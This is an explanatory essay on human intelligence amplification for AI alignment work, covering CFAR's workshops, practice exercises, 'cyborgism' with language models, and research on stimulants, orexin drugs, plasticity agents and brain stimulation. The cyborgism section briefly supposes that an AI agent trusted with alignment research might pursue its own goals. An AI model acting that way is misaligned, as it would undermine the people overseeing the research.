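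Salamon offers a similar explanation for CFAR's disappointing progress. In *Comment reply* (2022), which she labels as personal guesswork, she writes that CFAR kept classes if the staff believed in them and the students liked them and seemed changed by them. In her view, it gave too little weight to whether a class helped anyone make long-term progress on an outside problem. Checking that was slow and unrewarding, so instructors drifted towards lessons that felt powerful during class.

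She had hoped that concern about AI would keep the teaching focused on methods that work, since people who fear a catastrophe should want such methods. But feedback from AI safety research came too slowly to guide a curriculum, while staff could see within days whether a class had persuaded someone to take AI risk seriously or consider a career in the field.

Internal double crux became prominent partly for this reason. Salamon now suspects that it often helped people talk themselves into things by letting the more verbal part of the mind override sound doubts. She describes a man she calls Bob, who had burned out while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried, and he returned to the work. About a year later he burned out badly again. A single anecdote is weak evidence, though she says she has several like it.

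Salamon had a related problem at the workshops for computer scientists, where she taught honest reasoning but had reasons to hide her own confusion. MIRI kept much of its research secret, so she wanted participants to judge it by the quality of the thinking they saw. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet about opinions that might look foolish or contradict MIRI's. The reader who warned in 2016 about pressure to accept the community's view was right that this was a danger.

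She still found the programmes that supported MIRI's research sometimes fruitful, because the researchers could tell whether a technique had helped. One technique that gained credibility this way was a research version of Focusing, the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin's method of putting vague feelings into words. She also values the friendships and collaborations that began at workshops. A commenter on her post thought that CFAR had got "quite far", and that good feedback was even harder to find in AI safety than in teaching rationality.

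Critics and former staff have also described harm to people. In 2018 CFAR disbanded the alumni community's volunteer dispute council over its poor decisions about a community member whom others had accused of sexual harassment and manipulation. CFAR's director at the time apologised and said CFAR might not have given the council enough resources or oversight. Salamon writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) that many staff worked more than 60 hours a week and that many instructors had very hard times. She also fears that guests who practised deferring to instructors about their own minds became easier for cult leaders to exploit, and says she speaks from experience.

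### CFAR in 2025 and 2026

CFAR stopped its in-person workshops when the pandemic began in 2020 and stayed fairly quiet until the middle of 2025. It held a full workshop that November and scheduled another in Austin, Texas, for January 2026. About two thirds of the workshop material is old. The rest is meant to stop people from forcing a technique on themselves against their own judgement. In one new exercise, Questing, two participants take turns working on any problem they like for about ten minutes each, while the other helps as directed.

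The instructors now work very part-time, and Salamon says that CFAR no longer aims to recruit people to AI safety or to influence how AI turns out. She would rather close it than return to the old approach. Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director who wrote CFAR's handbook, publicly and strongly opposed the restart, although most of the responses Salamon heard supported it. The funding is modest, and Manifund's *CFAR 2025/6 Fundraiser* mentions two contributions during 2025, of $150,000 and $166,000.

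Salamon also says that randomised trials have not verified most of what CFAR teaches. So CFAR, which came closest to being a training school for alignment researchers, has given up that purpose without finding out whether the training could work.

### Practice with an answer key

Others have tried to supply the missing feedback. Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong forum, proposed in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) that people should build the feedback before looking for techniques. He borrows from deliberate practice, in which musicians and chess players work on specific weaknesses at the edge of their ability and get quick feedback.

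Arnold's exercises use puzzles that are confusing but have definite answers. In one, people work on a physics puzzle until they are 95% sure of their solution, however long that takes, and only then look up the answer. Afterwards they ask which thoughts helped and how they might have reached them sooner. Someone who is wrong much more often than one time in twenty learns that their feeling of certainty is unreliable. Another exercise uses *Baba Is You*, a video game in which players can change the rules of each level. Participants must plan a complete solution to a level before making a move.

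The second exercise is a small rehearsal for Yudkowsky's "first critical try". Both exercises train people to notice when their confidence is misplaced, an ability that he and Soares think alignment researchers lack. It is again unclear whether the skill would transfer, because a game designer makes sure that every level has a solution and that the player can see all the pieces, while in alignment nobody knows whether researchers have the right pieces. Arnold has mostly offered his own experience and that of participants, which cannot establish whether the skill transfers.

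Apprenticeship uses an experienced person's judgement in place of an answer key. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with established researchers for some months, works this way. Mentors can pass on what they know, but if Yudkowsky is right that the field cannot recognise real progress, they will also pass on their mistakes.

### Why methods of thinking are hard to improve

Benson-Tilsen attributes all these difficulties to the fact that nobody can see thinking happen. A programmer can rerun failed code one line at a time, and a chess player can replay a lost game. But a researcher who drops a good idea too early usually leaves no record of it and may not remember doing so. Other people therefore cannot examine the mistake, correct it, or copy what a better thinker would have done at that point.

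He names two further problems. One is that a method of thinking depends on circumstances its inventor does not control, so a habit that helps one person may do nothing for a colleague with a different temperament or job. The other is that people live among ideas and social pressures that spread at the expense of clear thought. A method has to withstand these, which limits how quickly people can learn it, how many can use it and how long it lasts. CFAR's history fits this account well. Its staff had a method for bringing a person's whole mind into agreement, and the pressure to recruit turned it into a way to persuade other people.

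One reply is that hardly anyone has tried. Schools mostly teach settled knowledge and give students problems with known answers. Doctoral students do learn to work on open problems, but largely by imitation, and few supervisors study how to teach this. A retreat of four and a half days is a poor test of what ten years of well-designed training might achieve. Ordinary schooling seems to raise intelligence a little, even though it doesn't aim to. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points.

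The reply is a good reason not to treat CFAR's results as a limit on what training can do, but it does not supply a method. Anyone designing the ten-year course would still need to know which lessons were working, and would face the problem CFAR failed to solve. Able researchers have also had about as much schooling as anyone gets, so the IQ estimate is weak evidence of what more would do for them. Training also tends to pass on the habits of the best existing thinkers, and there is nobody at Benson-Tilsen's target level to learn from.

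### Software and "cyborgism"

Tools avoid some of these problems because people can inspect and copy them. Benson-Tilsen's examples include the printing press, the search engine and the typechecker, a program that finds certain errors in code before it runs. Another is git, which lets thousands of programmers change the same software without overwriting one another's work. Each takes over a part of thinking that somebody could describe exactly. Nobody can yet describe how a person arrives at a new concept, which limits what such tools can do.

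Language models might escape this limit, because they can produce ideas that nobody programmed into them. The most developed proposal is *Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus. Its "cyborg" is a person who works so closely with a language model that the model extends their thinking. This is meant to avoid handing alignment research over to an AI agent, which might pursue its own goals.

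The person writes the start of a text and the model produces several continuations. The person keeps a promising one, edits it and asks for more. If a line of thought fails, they return to an earlier branch. A program called Loom displays the branches as a tree. The model contributes variety and broad knowledge, while the person chooses the direction. The essay argues from the experience of skilled users and does not measure how much their research improved. It also acknowledges that the same skills could speed up work on making AI more capable.

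Benson-Tilsen dismisses language models with the single word "no", as he does note-taking software. His account of tools suggests a reason. In cyborgism, where a researcher uses a language model to help them think, the researcher still has to do the hardest step, recognising which of many ideas is right, with judgement no better than before. More ideas help a researcher who has too few, but they do little for one who cannot tell which ones are sound.

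His dismissal dates from October 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. A researcher with a current model can get through more reading, programming and checking than one without, so the combination may already count as weak amplification. It is harder to see how it could become strong amplification on the pessimists' terms. If the model's judgement remains worse than the researcher's, the researcher's judgement still limits the work. If it becomes better, the researcher is approving work they cannot fully assess, which is the situation Yudkowsky and Soares hoped smarter humans would avoid.

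## Can drugs raise the ability to solve hard problems?

Unlike software, drugs might improve a researcher's own judgement. Many students and office workers already take prescription stimulants hoping to think better.

A drug could help by keeping someone awake and motivated, by bringing an impaired person back to normal, or by raising the best thinking that a healthy, rested person can do. The pessimists want the third. In a 2026 call for research proposals, Benson-Tilsen counted an enhancement as genuine only if it made people better at hard intellectual problems. He excluded drugs that only keep people awake, lift their mood or clear brain fog, and drugs that only raise scores on tests unrelated to hard problems.

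### Stimulants in rested, healthy adults

Most of the research concerns methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), amphetamine and modafinil. Methylphenidate and amphetamine treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Both increase the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that help to regulate motivation and alertness. Modafinil treats narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day, and scientists understand less about how it works.

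Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies that compared a single dose with a placebo in people who had slept normally. Their results are in SDs of the task scores:

| Drug | Type of task | Effect in SDs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | All tasks | +0.12 | Yes |
| Modafinil | Updating working memory | +0.28 | Yes |
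| Modafinil | Switching between rules | -0.02 | No |
| Methylphenidate | All tasks | +0.21 | Yes |
| Methylphenidate | Recall | +0.43 | Yes |
| Methylphenidate | Sustained attention | +0.42 | Yes |
| Methylphenidate | Inhibitory control | +0.27 | Yes |
| Methylphenidate | Switching between rules | +0.02 | No |
| Amphetamine | All tasks | +0.21 | No |

A gain of 0.21 SDs would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 58th, and a gain of 0.43 SDs would move them to the 67th. Updating means keeping track of the latest items in a changing list. Inhibitory control means holding back an automatic response, for example by naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. In a sustained attention task, people wait for occasional signals during a long, dull period and respond as fast as they can.

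Amphetamine had the same average effect as methylphenidate, but results varied so widely across studies that the true effect could be zero. The figures show only that no improvement has been reliably demonstrated, although Roberts and colleagues conclude that amphetamine produces none.

Even the positive results may overestimate the benefits, because another 22 papers lacked usable data and many of them reported no effect. Removing any one of four studies also makes the benefit of methylphenidate for inhibitory control statistically insignificant.

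An earlier analysis found similar results. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva, Hook and Farah, 2015) pooled 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, with 1,409 participants in total. The drugs improved inhibitory control and short-term recall by about 0.2 SDs. They improved recall after a delay of an hour to a week by 0.45 SDs, but there were signs that disappointing results on this measure had gone unpublished. For modafinil, *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) found an average gain of 0.10 SDs across 19 trials.

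All these tasks are much simpler than research. Ilieva and colleagues left out studies of intelligence and creativity, so their averages cannot show whether stimulants improve either. A few trials have used tasks closer to research. In Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, 48 men took a placebo on one day and either methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine on another. In one test, they had to find the rule behind a grid of shapes, as in many IQ tests. On methylphenidate, the men solved 74% of the puzzles they attempted, compared with 68% on the placebo. With only 16 men taking each drug, chance could easily explain that gap, but a trial this small could also miss a real benefit.

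Methylphenidate had a clearer effect on memory. A day after studying a list of 72 words, the men remembered about 21, compared with 14 after the placebo. They also felt less tired. Caffeine shortened their reaction times, and modafinil had no significant effect on any test.

*Enhancement stimulants* describes a trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, with enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect. The researchers measured memory, creativity and several kinds of mental control, and found no effect on any of them, although the participants believed they had done better on the drug. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* reports a trial that used a task closer to a student's ordinary work.

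### The knapsack experiment

The most informative experiment for the pessimists' purposes used problems that are hard even for computers when they are large. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) asked people to fill an imaginary knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed within a weight limit.

Filling the knapsack in order of value per kilogram, starting with the highest, is an obvious approach that can fail badly. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and the choices are a 6-kilogram item worth $12 and two 5-kilogram items worth $9 each. The first item has the most value per kilogram, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others. The best choice is the two lighter items, which are worth $18 together. With 10 or 12 items, as in the experiment, people need to search systematically.

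Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 took methylphenidate, dexamphetamine (a form of amphetamine), modafinil and a placebo in varying orders, one at each of four sessions at least a week apart. Neither they nor the staff knew which capsule was which. At each session, the participants attempted eight knapsack problems twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. The screen added up the weights and values, so the task required little arithmetic or memory.

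The participants worked harder when they took the drugs. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dexamphetamine, and they moved six or seven more items in or out of the knapsack. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Modafinil also seemed to increase effort, but the increase could be due to chance.

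The extra work did not produce better answers. Across the whole experiment, people found the best possible knapsack about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The average value of the knapsacks fell very slightly. The larger drop was in the quality of each move, which Bowman and colleagues measured as the average value gained per move. All three drugs lowered it by about as much as an increase in problem difficulty of one and a half steps on a scale from zero to four.

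This seems to be because people searched less systematically. The first full knapsack someone packs is a good guide to how well they will do, and on the drugs it had fewer items in common with the best solution. Participants then did more rearranging.

Bowman and colleagues found that, with all three drugs, people whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to be worse than average on the drug, and the reverse was true of weaker performers. Luck probably explains part of this, because someone who does unusually well in one session will usually do less well in the next. But luck alone would bring people back towards the average, not past it. If the result holds up, stimulants may be least useful to people who already solve problems well, as most alignment researchers presumably do.

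One experiment with 40 people is not enough to establish this. The participants had never used psychiatric drugs and took doses at the high end of clinical practice, so some may have found the feeling distracting. A knapsack problem, like the puzzles in Arnold's exercises, has a definite answer. But earlier studies found slight benefits from methylphenidate and modafinil in tasks with a large element of chance, where trying things at random can help.

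The experiment still gives a reason to doubt the rest of the evidence. Participants also took standard tests of reaction time, planning, memory and self-control. Neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how a drug would affect a participant's work on the knapsack problems. A small gain on a memory test is therefore poor evidence that a drug will help with a difficult problem.

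### Staying awake and sleeping less

If stimulants mainly increase effort, they should help most when people are tired, and recent brain research fits that idea. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of children aged 8 to 11 who had or had not taken a prescribed stimulant, and checked the results in a small drug trial with healthy adults. The drugs changed activity in regions involved in wakefulness and reward, but not in the networks associated with attention. They also reversed the effects of short sleep on the children's brains and behaviour.

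Trials with sleep-deprived adults give similar results. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, 11 student military pilots stayed awake for 24 hours. At two and four in the morning, they reacted faster to signals with modafinil than with a placebo. In *Caffeine and modafinil counteract sleep deprivation through distinct neurocognitive pathways*, people stayed awake for 36 hours. Modafinil made them faster and more accurate on a working-memory task than they had been at the start, although practice could explain some of the improvement. Caffeine mostly kept their performance from falling.

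According to *Sleep deprivation*, a review of research on lost sleep, repeated use of modafinil may not keep people sharp during long periods without sleep, and it may make them overconfident. This would worsen the misplaced confidence that Yudkowsky and Soares see in alignment research.

A more ambitious proposal is to reduce how much sleep people need. It relies on orexin, a signalling molecule that a small group of neurons releases to keep the brain awake. People with type 1 narcolepsy have lost most of these neurons. Drugs called orexin agonists replace the missing signal by activating the same receptors as orexin.

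These drugs work very well in patients. In 2025, Yves Dauvilliers and colleagues reported an eight-week trial of oveporexton, an orexin agonist made by Takeda, in 112 people with type 1 narcolepsy. The patients sat in a dim, quiet room and tried to stay awake for up to 40 minutes. Those on the drug lasted about 12 to 25 minutes longer than before treatment, depending on the dose, while the placebo group did not improve. Nearly half of those on the drug had insomnia, usually only for the first week, and about a third needed to urinate more urgently. Takeda announced later that year that two larger trials had also succeeded. It had abandoned an earlier orexin agonist after some patients developed liver damage.

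The benefit might not carry over to healthy people, who already have orexin, but two results suggest that some of it does. Alkermes, another drug company, reported in 2025 that its orexin agonist helped people with type 2 narcolepsy, most of whom have normal orexin levels. Centessa reported in 2024 that its own orexin agonist nearly doubled how long sleep-deprived healthy volunteers could stay awake in the same kind of test.

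But a drug that keeps people awake doesn't necessarily reduce their need for sleep. Sleep helps the brain store memories and recover from the day, and a drug could hide sleepiness without doing either. In a 2003 study by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, volunteers who slept six hours a night for two weeks ended up performing as badly as people who had missed at least one whole night, yet they felt only slightly sleepy. A drug that removed the remaining sleepiness would make the impairment even harder to notice.

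Advocates point to people who seem to thrive on little sleep. In 2009 Ying He and colleagues described a mother and daughter with a rare mutation in a gene called DEC2, who slept a little over six hours a night. Later work in mice suggested that the mutation allows the brain to make more orexin. But in 2022 Michael Weedon and colleagues looked for carriers of this and similar mutations among about 190,000 people and found no link with unusually short sleep, which weakens the human evidence. Nobody has shown that healthy adults can take an orexin agonist for months, sleep less and think as well as before.

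If it worked, the gain could be considerable for a field with few researchers. Someone who slept six hours instead of eight would have 14 more waking hours a week. Spending half of those on research would turn a 40-hour week into a 47-hour week, so six people could do the work of about seven. Advocates of mind enhancement have guessed that existing methods, including stimulants, could raise performance by 10 to 30%, though nobody has measured such a gain in researchers.

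More hours would help with experiments, programming and reading, where progress depends largely on how much work people do. They would do little to help the field recognise real progress, which Yudkowsky says it cannot do. In his 2024 overview, Benson-Tilsen rejects a suggestion to rotate several stimulants and other drugs ("AAHHH NOOO"). He dismisses even good sleep as a way to produce geniuses.

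### Making adult brains more childlike

He takes more seriously a different kind of drug, one that might let adults learn in ways normally open only to children. Children learn some things, including the sounds of a language, far more easily than adults do. During critical periods, experience rewires certain brain circuits unusually easily. The brain later restricts this flexibility, or plasticity, and the drug would remove those restrictions.

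Benson-Tilsen's overview compares the signalling molecules that might do this to hormones, because a single hormone can start a large, coordinated change throughout the body. His 2026 call for proposals adds an evolutionary argument for a way around Algernon's law. Evolution may have favoured people who try out ways of thinking in childhood and then settle into the ones that work, whereas a scientist might prefer to keep exploring.

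Researchers have found several ways to restore plasticity in animals. One is to dissolve perineuronal nets, meshes of sugars and proteins that form around certain neurons as critical periods end and help hold their connections in place. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues used an enzyme to do this in the visual cortex of adult rats. When they closed one of a rat's eyes, its cortex began to respond more strongly to the open eye, a change that normally happens only in young animals.

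Another method changes which genes a neuron can use. DNA winds around proteins called histones, and chemical tags on the histones keep it loose enough for the cell to read. Enzymes called histone deacetylases (HDACs) remove these tags, so the DNA winds more tightly and many genes become inactive. HDAC inhibitors block these enzymes, which may reactivate genes that helped the young brain rewire itself.

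The best-known human test used valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder that also inhibits HDACs. In 2013, Judit Gervain and colleagues studied whether it could help adults acquire absolute pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. People with this ability nearly always had musical training in early childhood. The team gave 24 young men with little musical training either valproate or a placebo for about two weeks. During the second week, the men practised matching six notes to six people's names.

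They then heard 18 notes. Guessing would give three correct answers on average. The men on valproate averaged 5.1 and those on the placebo 3.5. When the groups swapped treatments and learned new names for the notes, valproate no longer gave an advantage. The researchers suspected that the first set of names had interfered with the second, but a chance result in the first round would produce the same pattern.

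Even at the better score, the men got more than two thirds of the notes wrong, which is far from absolute pitch. No independent team appears to have published a replication. Training without drugs may also achieve more than people used to think. Yetta Wong and colleagues reported in 2025 that after eight weeks of practice, 12 musicians could name an average of seven of the 12 notes quickly and accurately.

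Psychedelic drugs may have a related effect. Romain Nardou and colleagues found in 2023 that several of them, including LSD and psilocybin, reopened, in adult mice, a critical period for learning to associate a place with the company of other mice. Benson-Tilsen writes only "stop" about psychedelics as a route to higher intelligence, without giving a reason.

Faster learning would not necessarily make anyone better at research. Children pick up accents more easily than their parents but are much worse at mathematics. Adults may also have permanently lost some of their childhood ability to learn, because a growing brain removes many of its long-range connections. A drug that makes the remaining connections easier to change cannot restore the ones that were removed.

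Loosening connections could also damage what a person already knows. In 2009, Nadine Gogolla and colleagues showed that perineuronal nets protect fear memories in adult mice. When they dissolved the nets in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, the mice could lose newly learned fears completely, as very young mice can. This might help someone with trauma. But in 2018, Elise Thompson and colleagues dissolved nets in part of the visual cortex of rats, and the animals had trouble recalling fears they had learned weeks earlier. A researcher's expertise consists of memories built over decades, and nobody knows how to make a brain more plastic while protecting them.

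The nets also help keep brain activity stable, so removing them might cause seizures. Pathologists have found fewer of them in the brains of people who had schizophrenia. Treatment could also affect personality. If it made an adult as impressionable as a child, the people and ideas around them during treatment could change what they want, which would be a form of value drift.

Cellular reprogramming would go further than a drug that loosens connections. Switching on four genes can turn an adult cell into a stem cell, and a short burst of the same genes can make an old cell behave more like a young one without changing its type. In 2020, Alba Rodríguez-Matellán and colleagues repeatedly switched the genes on and off in middle-aged and older mice, which then did better on a memory test. This restored a function that declines with age, but did not take healthy young animals beyond their normal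 limit. If the genes stay on too long, cells can lose their specialised identity or form tumours.

Benson-Tilsen told applicants in 2026 that the existing work he knew of was not ambitious enough. He wanted to hear about safe ways to loosen perineuronal nets, grow more long-range connections or return neurons to a more youthful state. He said he might also support a selective HDAC inhibitor that offered a modest but real gain, though he would need convincing. He remained sceptical of the whole approach because the brain changes that come with growing up may be irreversible and a large intervention could cause mental illness.

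A trial would have to follow healthy volunteers for years to find out whether they did better research, and it would put their memories at risk. Patients have a stronger reason to accept that risk, so the first people to try these treatments will probably be those who need to relearn something, such as speech after a stroke or the use of an eye that their brain has ignored since childhood.

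## Can brain stimulation make people smarter?

Brain stimulation can change the activity of one region at a chosen moment, whereas a drug travels in the blood and affects the whole brain. Most techniques that researchers test on healthy volunteers work from outside the head, without surgery, but the scalp and skull weaken or spread much of the signal.

### How each technique acts on neurons

The cheapest techniques pass a weak current, usually 1 to 4 milliamps, between electrodes on the scalp. At this strength, a direct current, which flows steadily in one direction, can't make neurons fire. According to *Neuromodulation and rehabilitation of post-stroke cognitive impairment*, it slightly changes the voltage across their membranes, so they fire more or less readily in response to other neurons. In most stimulation studies of working memory, an electrode sits over the dorsolateral prefrontal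 cortex, a region behind the upper forehead that helps people hold information in mind and work on it.

An alternating current keeps reversing direction, so it leaves the average voltage unchanged. Researchers use it to try to synchronize the brain's own electrical rhythms with the current. Memory researchers often choose frequencies of 4 to 8 or about 40 cycles a second, according to *The moderating effects of sex, age, and education*.

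Random-noise stimulation uses a current that fluctuates unpredictably. One proposed explanation for its effects is stochastic resonance, in which noise makes a weak signal easier to detect. If a neuron's input is just below the level at which it fires, added noise may push it above that level. Noise may have no effect on an input that is already strong enough, or may obscure it.

None of these currents is precise. In 2018 Mihály Vöröslakos and colleagues measured them in human cadavers and found that the scalp and skull kept up to about three quarters of the current from reaching the brain. *Reinterpreting published tDCS results* (tDCS is direct-current stimulation) proposes that the current also excites nerves in the head and neck, so some of the effect may begin outside the brain. In one experiment it discusses, 32 people did a memory task for an hour, and ten minutes of current helped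 them keep up their performance as they tired. If the current mainly keeps people alert, it would have the same limits as a stimulant drug.

Magnetic stimulation is much stronger. A brief pulse of electricity through a coil held against the head creates a magnetic field, which passes through the skull and induces a current in the brain strong enough to make neurons fire. A typical coil affects an area a centimetre or two across and reaches only a few centimetres below the scalp.

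Focused ultrasound can reach deeper. Sound waves from many directions meet at one point, where the pressure seems to open channels in the membranes of neurons. In 2025 Eleanor Martin, Bradley Treeby and colleagues described a helmet with 256 sound sources that could target a small structure deep in the brain. In a few volunteers, stimulating that structure changed activity in the connected visual cortex for at least 40 minutes.

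In neurofeedback, electrodes or a scanner record a person's brain activity without delivering energy to the brain. A computer turns some feature of that activity, such as the strength of one rhythm, into a moving bar or a sound. The person tries different mental strategies and keeps those that move the bar the right way. Scalp electrodes respond quickly but cannot locate activity well, while scanners locate it better but lag several seconds behind.

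### Effects on memory and reasoning

Direct current has the largest body of evidence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, pooled 23 randomised trials in which healthy adults did mental exercises with either real or sham current. A sham device typically switches off after producing a brief tingle, so that participants cannot tell which kind they are getting. The extra gain from real current, in SDs, was small:

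| Working-memory result | Trials | Extra gain in SDs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 23 | +0.19 | Yes |
| Tasks people had practised | 9 | +0.42 | Yes |
| Tasks they had not practised | 19 | +0.13 | No |
| All tasks, at a later follow-up | 10 | +0.18 | Borderline |

The gap between practised and unpractised tasks was not itself statistically significant, so the trials do not establish whether the benefit transfers. They were also an easy test of transfer, because the unpractised tasks all measured working memory and some closely resembled the training. Wang and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be low in only one of the 40 sets of results they rated.

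Estimates have fallen as more trials have come in. *A meta-analysis of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* put the extra gain for healthy older adults at 0.35 SDs, but Wang and colleagues later put it at 0.17, which was not statistically significant. In 2017 Jonna Nilsson and colleagues gave 123 older adults 20 sessions of memory training and found that real current added almost nothing.

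Results for a single session are weaker still. In 2015, Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter combined studies of effects on healthy people's thinking that more than one research group had measured, and found no reliable effect. Other researchers objected that the experiments were too different to combine. A later analysis, *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation*, found a link between stimulation and working memory, but stimulation explained at most 2.5 to 4% of the variation in performance. The survey of earlier work in *Repetitive Gamma-tACS Improves the Reaction Times of Healthy Young Adults* shows that reviewers disagree about whether current works better before a task or during it.

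*A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) combined 56 studies of alternating current stimulation and found a small average benefit. One of the few results on reasoning comes from a small 2013 experiment by Emiliano Santarnecchi and colleagues, in which a current of 40 cycles a second helped people solve the harder puzzles in an IQ-style test faster. In a later study by the same group, people who had been slow at the puzzles gained the most.

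Magnetic stimulation once seemed to offer a more lasting improvement. In 2014 Jane Wang and colleagues used it on 16 healthy adults on five consecutive days, targeting a region connected to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. The participants became better at remembering which word went with which face. In a larger 2020 study by Joshua Hendrikse and colleagues, the stimulation changed the connections between brain regions but did not improve this kind of memory.

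Ultrasound research is at an earlier stage. In 2014 Wynn Legon and colleagues aimed ultrasound at the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the hand, and volunteers became better at telling whether one pin or two was touching a finger. That was a real change in perception, but far from better reasoning. In 2024 Benjamin Kop and colleagues found that the audible sound ultrasound devices can make could by itself explain some effects that researchers had credited to stimulation. A commenter on the overview by tsvibt (Benson-Tilsen) complained that nobody had fully explored ultrasound, and saw no reason to think it weaker than signalling molecules. This is a fair case for more experiments, but nobody appears to have shown that ultrasound makes healthy adults better at hard problems.

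Small studies have reported that neurofeedback improves memory or the ability to rotate shapes in the mind, but many compared it with no training. People who spend hours concentrating on a screen, with attentive staff and impressive equipment, may improve for reasons unrelated to the signal. In a fairer test, half the participants see a recording of someone else's brain activity instead of their own. In a trial of this kind published in 2021, 144 children with ADHD received either real or false feedback, and both groups improved about equally. Healthy adults might respond differently, but a convincing study of them would need the same kind of control.

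### Random noise and mental arithmetic

The most encouraging experiments for an intellectual skill combine random electrical noise with arithmetic practice. In the 2013 study *Long-Term Enhancement of Brain Function and Cognition*, people practised arithmetic for five days while receiving either noise over the prefrontal cortex or sham stimulation. Those who received the noise learned faster, whether they worked out answers by a rule or memorised them. The benefit was still there in the few who returned six months later. Tests of attention and mental rotation showed no change, so the gain seemed specific to arithmetic.

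*Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version, also run over five days. The researchers divided 72 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 into three equal groups. One received noise over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, one over the parietal cortex (towards the back of the head), and one received sham stimulation. The study was double-blind. Participants practised for half an hour each day, and the researchers measured how long they took to answer correctly.

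Prefrontal noise helped with problems that required calculation. The stimulated group solved them roughly half a second faster than the sham group, which took about three seconds. The gap then seemed to shrink by about 80 milliseconds a day, though this trend narrowly missed statistical significance. If the trend is real, stimulation gave people an early gain that they would largely have reached through practice alone. Parietal noise had no reliable effect, and neither kind helped people memorise answers, so the 2013 result for memorising did not replicate.

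The benefit went mainly to people whose brain scans predicted slow learning. In the sham group, participants learned calculation better if activity in their prefrontal and parietal regions rose and fell together before training. Participants with a weaker link did as well as the others, or better, when they received prefrontal noise. But noise seemed to harm learning in people whose link strengthened most during the week. *Human neuronal excitation/inhibition balance explains and predicts neurostimulation induced learning benefits* also traced the differences between people to the state of their brains beforehand.

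Zacharopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that stimulation had changed working memory, but they suspect it helped people sustain their attention. They did not test how long the benefit lasted or whether it would appear outside the laboratory. They had also expected the stimulation to alter the levels of two signalling chemicals in the brain, GABA and glutamate, but it did not reliably do so.

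Stochastic resonance predicts that noise should help most when a signal is weak. Consistent with this, Popescu, Krause and colleagues (2016) had already found, in *Transcranial random noise stimulation mitigates increased difficulty in an arithmetic learning task*, that the benefit depended on the task's difficulty. The theory also implies that very able people have little to gain. Krause, Dresler and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition*, tested this on a 46-year-old world champion in mental calculation. He broke numbers of 100 or 120 digits into six-digit prime factors, with and without noise stimulation over his prefrontal cortex. The stimulation made no significant difference to his speed or accuracy.

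They then gave multiplication problems to six Oxford postgraduates in mathematical subjects. The students got 68% right with sham stimulation and 38% with real noise. Six people are far too few to establish that stimulation harms the gifted, and the difference barely reached statistical significance. But the postgraduates resemble alignment researchers much more closely than the average volunteer does, and the hint of harm is consistent with the knapsack experiment, in which stimulant drugs seemed to help the best problem-solvers least.

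Stimulation can also improve one skill while impairing another. In 2013 Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh applied direct current to people's brains while they learned a set of invented number symbols. Stimulating the parietal cortex helped them learn the symbols but made their use of them less automatic. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex had the opposite effect. Testing only one of these abilities would have missed the trade-off.

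### A 13-point gain in two weeks

IQ tests cover more kinds of thinking than arithmetic lessons do, but people tend to score higher the second time they take one. They remember some questions, spend less time on instructions and know which strategies work. In 2007, John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies of retesting and found an average gain of about a quarter of an SD, or 4 IQ points. The gain was larger when people retook the same test.

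Practice effects can make an ineffective treatment look good, or a harmful one look harmless. In 2015 Kristin Sellers and colleagues gave healthy adults a full IQ test, then repeated it after real or sham direct current stimulation over the frontal cortex. Scores rose in every group, so without the sham group the researchers would have seen only an improvement. But scores rose less after real stimulation, which suggests that it did harm.

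*Increasing IQ is trivial* (George3d6, 2024), a popular LessWrong post, shows how easily this problem can arise. George3d6 reported gaining 13 IQ points in 14 days, during which he spent about three hours a day on light directed at the head, physical exercises, breathing techniques, drugs, massage and meditation. He took four tests before and after, and recruited one housemate of similar age and ability as a control. To keep the housemate motivated, he offered to pay for every point gained.

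The headline figure covers only the non-verbal questions. Across all the questions, George3d6 gained 8.5 points and the housemate gained 2, so the advantage was 6.5 points. Commenters on *Increasing IQ is trivial* also noticed that both men had taken the same tests twice, and that some of the tests show the answers at the end. They noticed too that George3d6 had spent as long or longer on the tests the second time, while the housemate had spent the same time or less.

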